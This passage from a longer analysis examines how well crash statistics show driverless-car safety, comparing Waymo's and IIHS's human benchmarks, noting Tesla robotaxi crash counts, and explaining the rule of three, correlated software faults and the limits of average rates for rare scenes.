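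The two sides would predict different results if researchers removed several kinds of situation from the driving data and trained models on one, four and 16 times as much of the rest. If failures on familiar kinds kept falling while failures on the removed kinds stayed level, that would count against the view that scale is enough. The Fail2Drive results are weak evidence against that view, because newer models drove better overall but lost about the same share of their success on altered routes as older ones. However, those models differ in design as well as data, and all learned from far less driving than Musk has in mind. Continued failures in a very large commercial fleet would be more direct evidence against his view, if they came from misread scenes and not from badly chosen priorities.

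The critics' view would be hard to defend if failures on the kinds of scene removed from training fell steadily with more data, to the level of attentive people who had no warning of the hazard. The model would have to achieve this in a closed loop and still perform as well when researchers removed familiar clues, as they did with the traffic cones in PlanT 2.0's roadwork scene. The critics would also need to commit to this standard before the test. Otherwise they could attribute any success to memorized examples, just as supporters of scale could answer any failure by asking for more data.

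## What crash rates show about rare failures

Supporters of driverless cars argue that even if the cars stay worse than people in strange scenes, the ordinary crashes they prevent may far outweigh the strange ones they cause, provided they crash much less often overall. Waymo adds that its crash rates could not be so much lower than people's if its cars were unable to handle many of the difficult situations that drivers meet. It also cites a RAND Corporation modeling study in which introducing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

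### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
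| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

In the first row, Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85 to 99 percent if the benchmark is right.

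The reduction also depends on the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 for the benchmark. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 for the benchmark. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169. In many of these, another driver hits the Waymo car from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

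The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, with 56.7 million driven by Waymo up to January 2025. It reports that, at junctions, Waymo vehicles had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent).

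### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has had to report even light contact to NHTSA. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make Waymo look far worse against human drivers than it is. Waymo instead compares crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, because police and NHTSA records both capture those more reliably.

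Waymo bases its benchmark on police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense neighborhoods. It also corrects for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent below it, rather than 82 percent.

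Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's record corresponds to the second rate, so it should be compared with the national rate for crashed vehicles. In 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally and 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the 1.9 figure would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to people, as it is.

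Waymo cannot control for every difference between its cars and the human drivers it compares them with. It has no mileage data by time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that the human-driven fleet includes many old cars. They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

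*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, which suggests that newer equipment explains little of the difference. There is no comparable figure for alert, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

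### An independent comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, reports a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

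| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3 percent higher. Judging what people would report is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

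The human benchmarks from Waymo and IIHS differ greatly in places. For San Francisco, Waymo gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS give 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense districts it serves and IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than people on either benchmark, so that finding is well supported, but the exact size of the reduction depends on which is used. It was 90 percent with Waymo's figures and 76 percent with IIHS's.

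IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes complete mileage. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. But a company's mix could look normal even if its cars crashed ten times as often as people.

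### Tesla's robotaxis

Waymo's results don't apply to Tesla, whose robotaxis use different sensors and software. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by early 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Electrek, reposted in SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Even if that mileage is right, 14 crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

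Electrek concluded that Tesla's cars crashed almost four times as often as people have minor collisions. The comparison is unfair because Tesla's reports include events such as backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph. A rough alternative is to compare Tesla with Waymo, using Waymo's reports to NHTSA. Infobae counts 797 of these in six months. If those were the first six months of 2026, Waymo filed about one report for every 126,000 driverless miles. Tesla appears to do worse on this measure too, although the two fleets drive in different places.

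Tesla's figures also don't measure driverless operation, because a safety monitor in the car could intervene in nearly all those miles. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in at least two crashes, one of them into a barricade at a construction site. The monitors probably prevented some crashes, while the remote operators caused some that the software might have avoided. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in a newsletter critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) says that robotaxi crashes have since grown faster than mileage.

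### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. A short calculation shows how many it would need. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is

e^(−rN)

This falls to 5 percent when rN = ln 20 ≈ 3. After N miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that it matches a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US figure for 2024, a fleet would have to drive

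3 ÷ (1.2 / 100 million) = 250 million miles

without a death. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which raises the requirement to 273 million miles. At the 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates for the first quarter of 2026, it would be 303 million. The safer human driving becomes, the more miles a fleet needs to match it.

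Waymo's total is almost exactly 273 million miles, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the crash counts in a comparison that ignores fault. With one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.74/N, and the requirement for 2025 becomes 431 million miles.

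The national rate is a poor match for Waymo because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues provide a better comparison. On the surface streets they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's one fatal crash in 271 million miles gives an upper bound of 1.75, which is below the human rate. With two fatal crashes, the bound would be 2.3, and the data would no longer show that Waymo's rate is lower. There may have been other fatal crashes, since the news report covers only June 2025 to May 2026.

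Simulation provides some evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations covered only crashes that happened to human drivers, so they do not test for new kinds of fatal crash that the software might introduce.

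### When every car has the same fault

The rule of three and Waymo's confidence intervals both treat each mile as an independent trial. This assumption doesn't fit well when cars run the same software.

Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on any given day. On average there will be four crashes a day, and rarely more than ten. Now suppose that 4,000 identical cars share a fault, and that one day in 1,000 something, such as a citywide power cut, makes them all crash. The average is again four a day. But there is a 48 percent chance that two years of records contain no such day:

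0.999^730 ≈ 0.48

If every car in a fleet shared a fault that nothing had yet triggered, the fleet would have a perfect record, however many million miles it had driven. A real fault would rarely affect every car at once, but several Waymo cars have entered the same closed freeway on the same day, so failures in different cars are not independent.

Shared software also lets a company correct every car. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a company whose automated cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, one fault affected all 223 vehicles in the resulting recall, and Avride was due to update them by August 31.

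Human drivers can't be updated this way. People kept dying under trucks year after year, although the hazard is well known. But better roads, cars and laws can make human errors rarer or less deadly, and by early 2026 US traffic deaths had fallen for 16 quarters in a row. Software can be improved faster, but only if the update works. The school-bus failures began with an update and continued after the recall.

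The value of a quick fix also depends on the size of the fleet. If a fault causes one crash every 10 million miles and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, the fleet will have about four crashes during a ten-week repair. A fleet ten times as large would have about 40 in that time. Engineers would probably discover the fault sooner with the larger fleet, but they would still need time to correct and test the software.

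### New roads and new software

A crash rate applies only to the roads and software it was measured on. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, so its headline figures don't measure how its cars handle freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

Even among these cities, the human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo's 82 percent reduction may not hold in the next city, because both rates may change.

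Pooling all the miles can also hide a recent decline in safety. About 50 million of the 271 million miles came in the second quarter of 2026. If the injury-crash rate had been 50 percent higher in those three months than before, the overall rate would have risen by only 9 percent, and the reduction would have shrunk by less than two percentage points. Waymo's earlier totals make a large decline unlikely, since it reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes at both 170 million and 220 million miles. But an update that made one uncommon situation much more dangerous would barely change these figures.

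Insurers face the same difficulty when a fleet moves to new roads. A common solution is to combine the new record with the old one, giving the new record a weight of

Z = n / (n + k)

where n is the mileage on the new roads and k reflects how much rates usually differ between places. With k at 20 million miles, a fleet that has driven 5 million miles on freeways gets a weight of 20 percent for its freeway record, and the other 80 percent of the estimate comes from elsewhere. This may be a sensible way to set a premium, but most of the estimate then describes roads that aren't freeways.

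### Who bears the risk

A lower average injury rate could still leave some people worse off. If a fleet prevented ten injuries to drunk drivers but caused five to road workers, total injuries would fall, but the workers would have reason to object.

Waymo's data are somewhat reassuring about pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Its cars had 24 injury crashes involving these groups, while the benchmark predicts 201. Their share of all injury crashes also fell, from about 20 percent to 13 percent, so Waymo has not reduced injuries to people in cars by putting these groups at greater risk. The independent evidence on cyclists is much weaker, because the IIHS result is based on only three crashes and is compatible with either a large reduction or a rate more than three times that of human drivers.

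Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside, which accounts for some of the reduction in injuries. That part of the reduction benefits the public as long as empty trips don't add much traffic, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether its cars are occupied, fell by about as much as injuries.

Crash statistics also don't separate out children getting off a school bus or crews working in a closed lane. Waymo's cars have put both groups at risk, but the reported incidents caused no collisions, so they don't count toward its crash rate. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down real-world edge cases, Infobae reports.

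### What an average rate can say about the next unfamiliar scene

The average crash rate is the right starting point for deciding whether a fleet should replace ordinary drivers on roads it already serves, because the total includes any strange failure that injured someone there. But the average cannot show whether driverless cars do worse than people in strange scenes. In this table, the totals are Waymo's, but the split between types of scene is invented.

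| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| In familiar scenes | 3.72 | 0.42 |
| In unfamiliar scenes | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.77 | 0.67 |

These driverless cars are five times as dangerous as human drivers in unfamiliar scenes but still have 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall. So even if the central argument is right that automated vehicles will fail in places where people would not, a fleet of them could still make the roads much safer.

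The total number of injury crashes does limit how much harm unfamiliar scenes can have caused. In the earlier long-tail example, a car meets an odd situation every 10,000 miles, so Waymo's fleet would have met about 27,000 of them. Even if all of its roughly 183 injury crashes had happened in odd situations, only about 0.7 percent of those situations would have led to an injury. This supports Waymo's claim that its cars, with their fallbacks and remote staff, get through most difficult situations without hurting anyone.

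A fleet's crash record is much weaker evidence about how it handles any particular situation than about its overall safety. In 300 million miles of driving, a kind of scene that occurs once in 100 million miles would come up about three times. If the cars handled all three correctly, their chance of failing at the next one could still be as high as 63 percent, because a system that fails that often has a 5 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row. The record provides no direct evidence of how the cars would handle a kind of scene they have never met.
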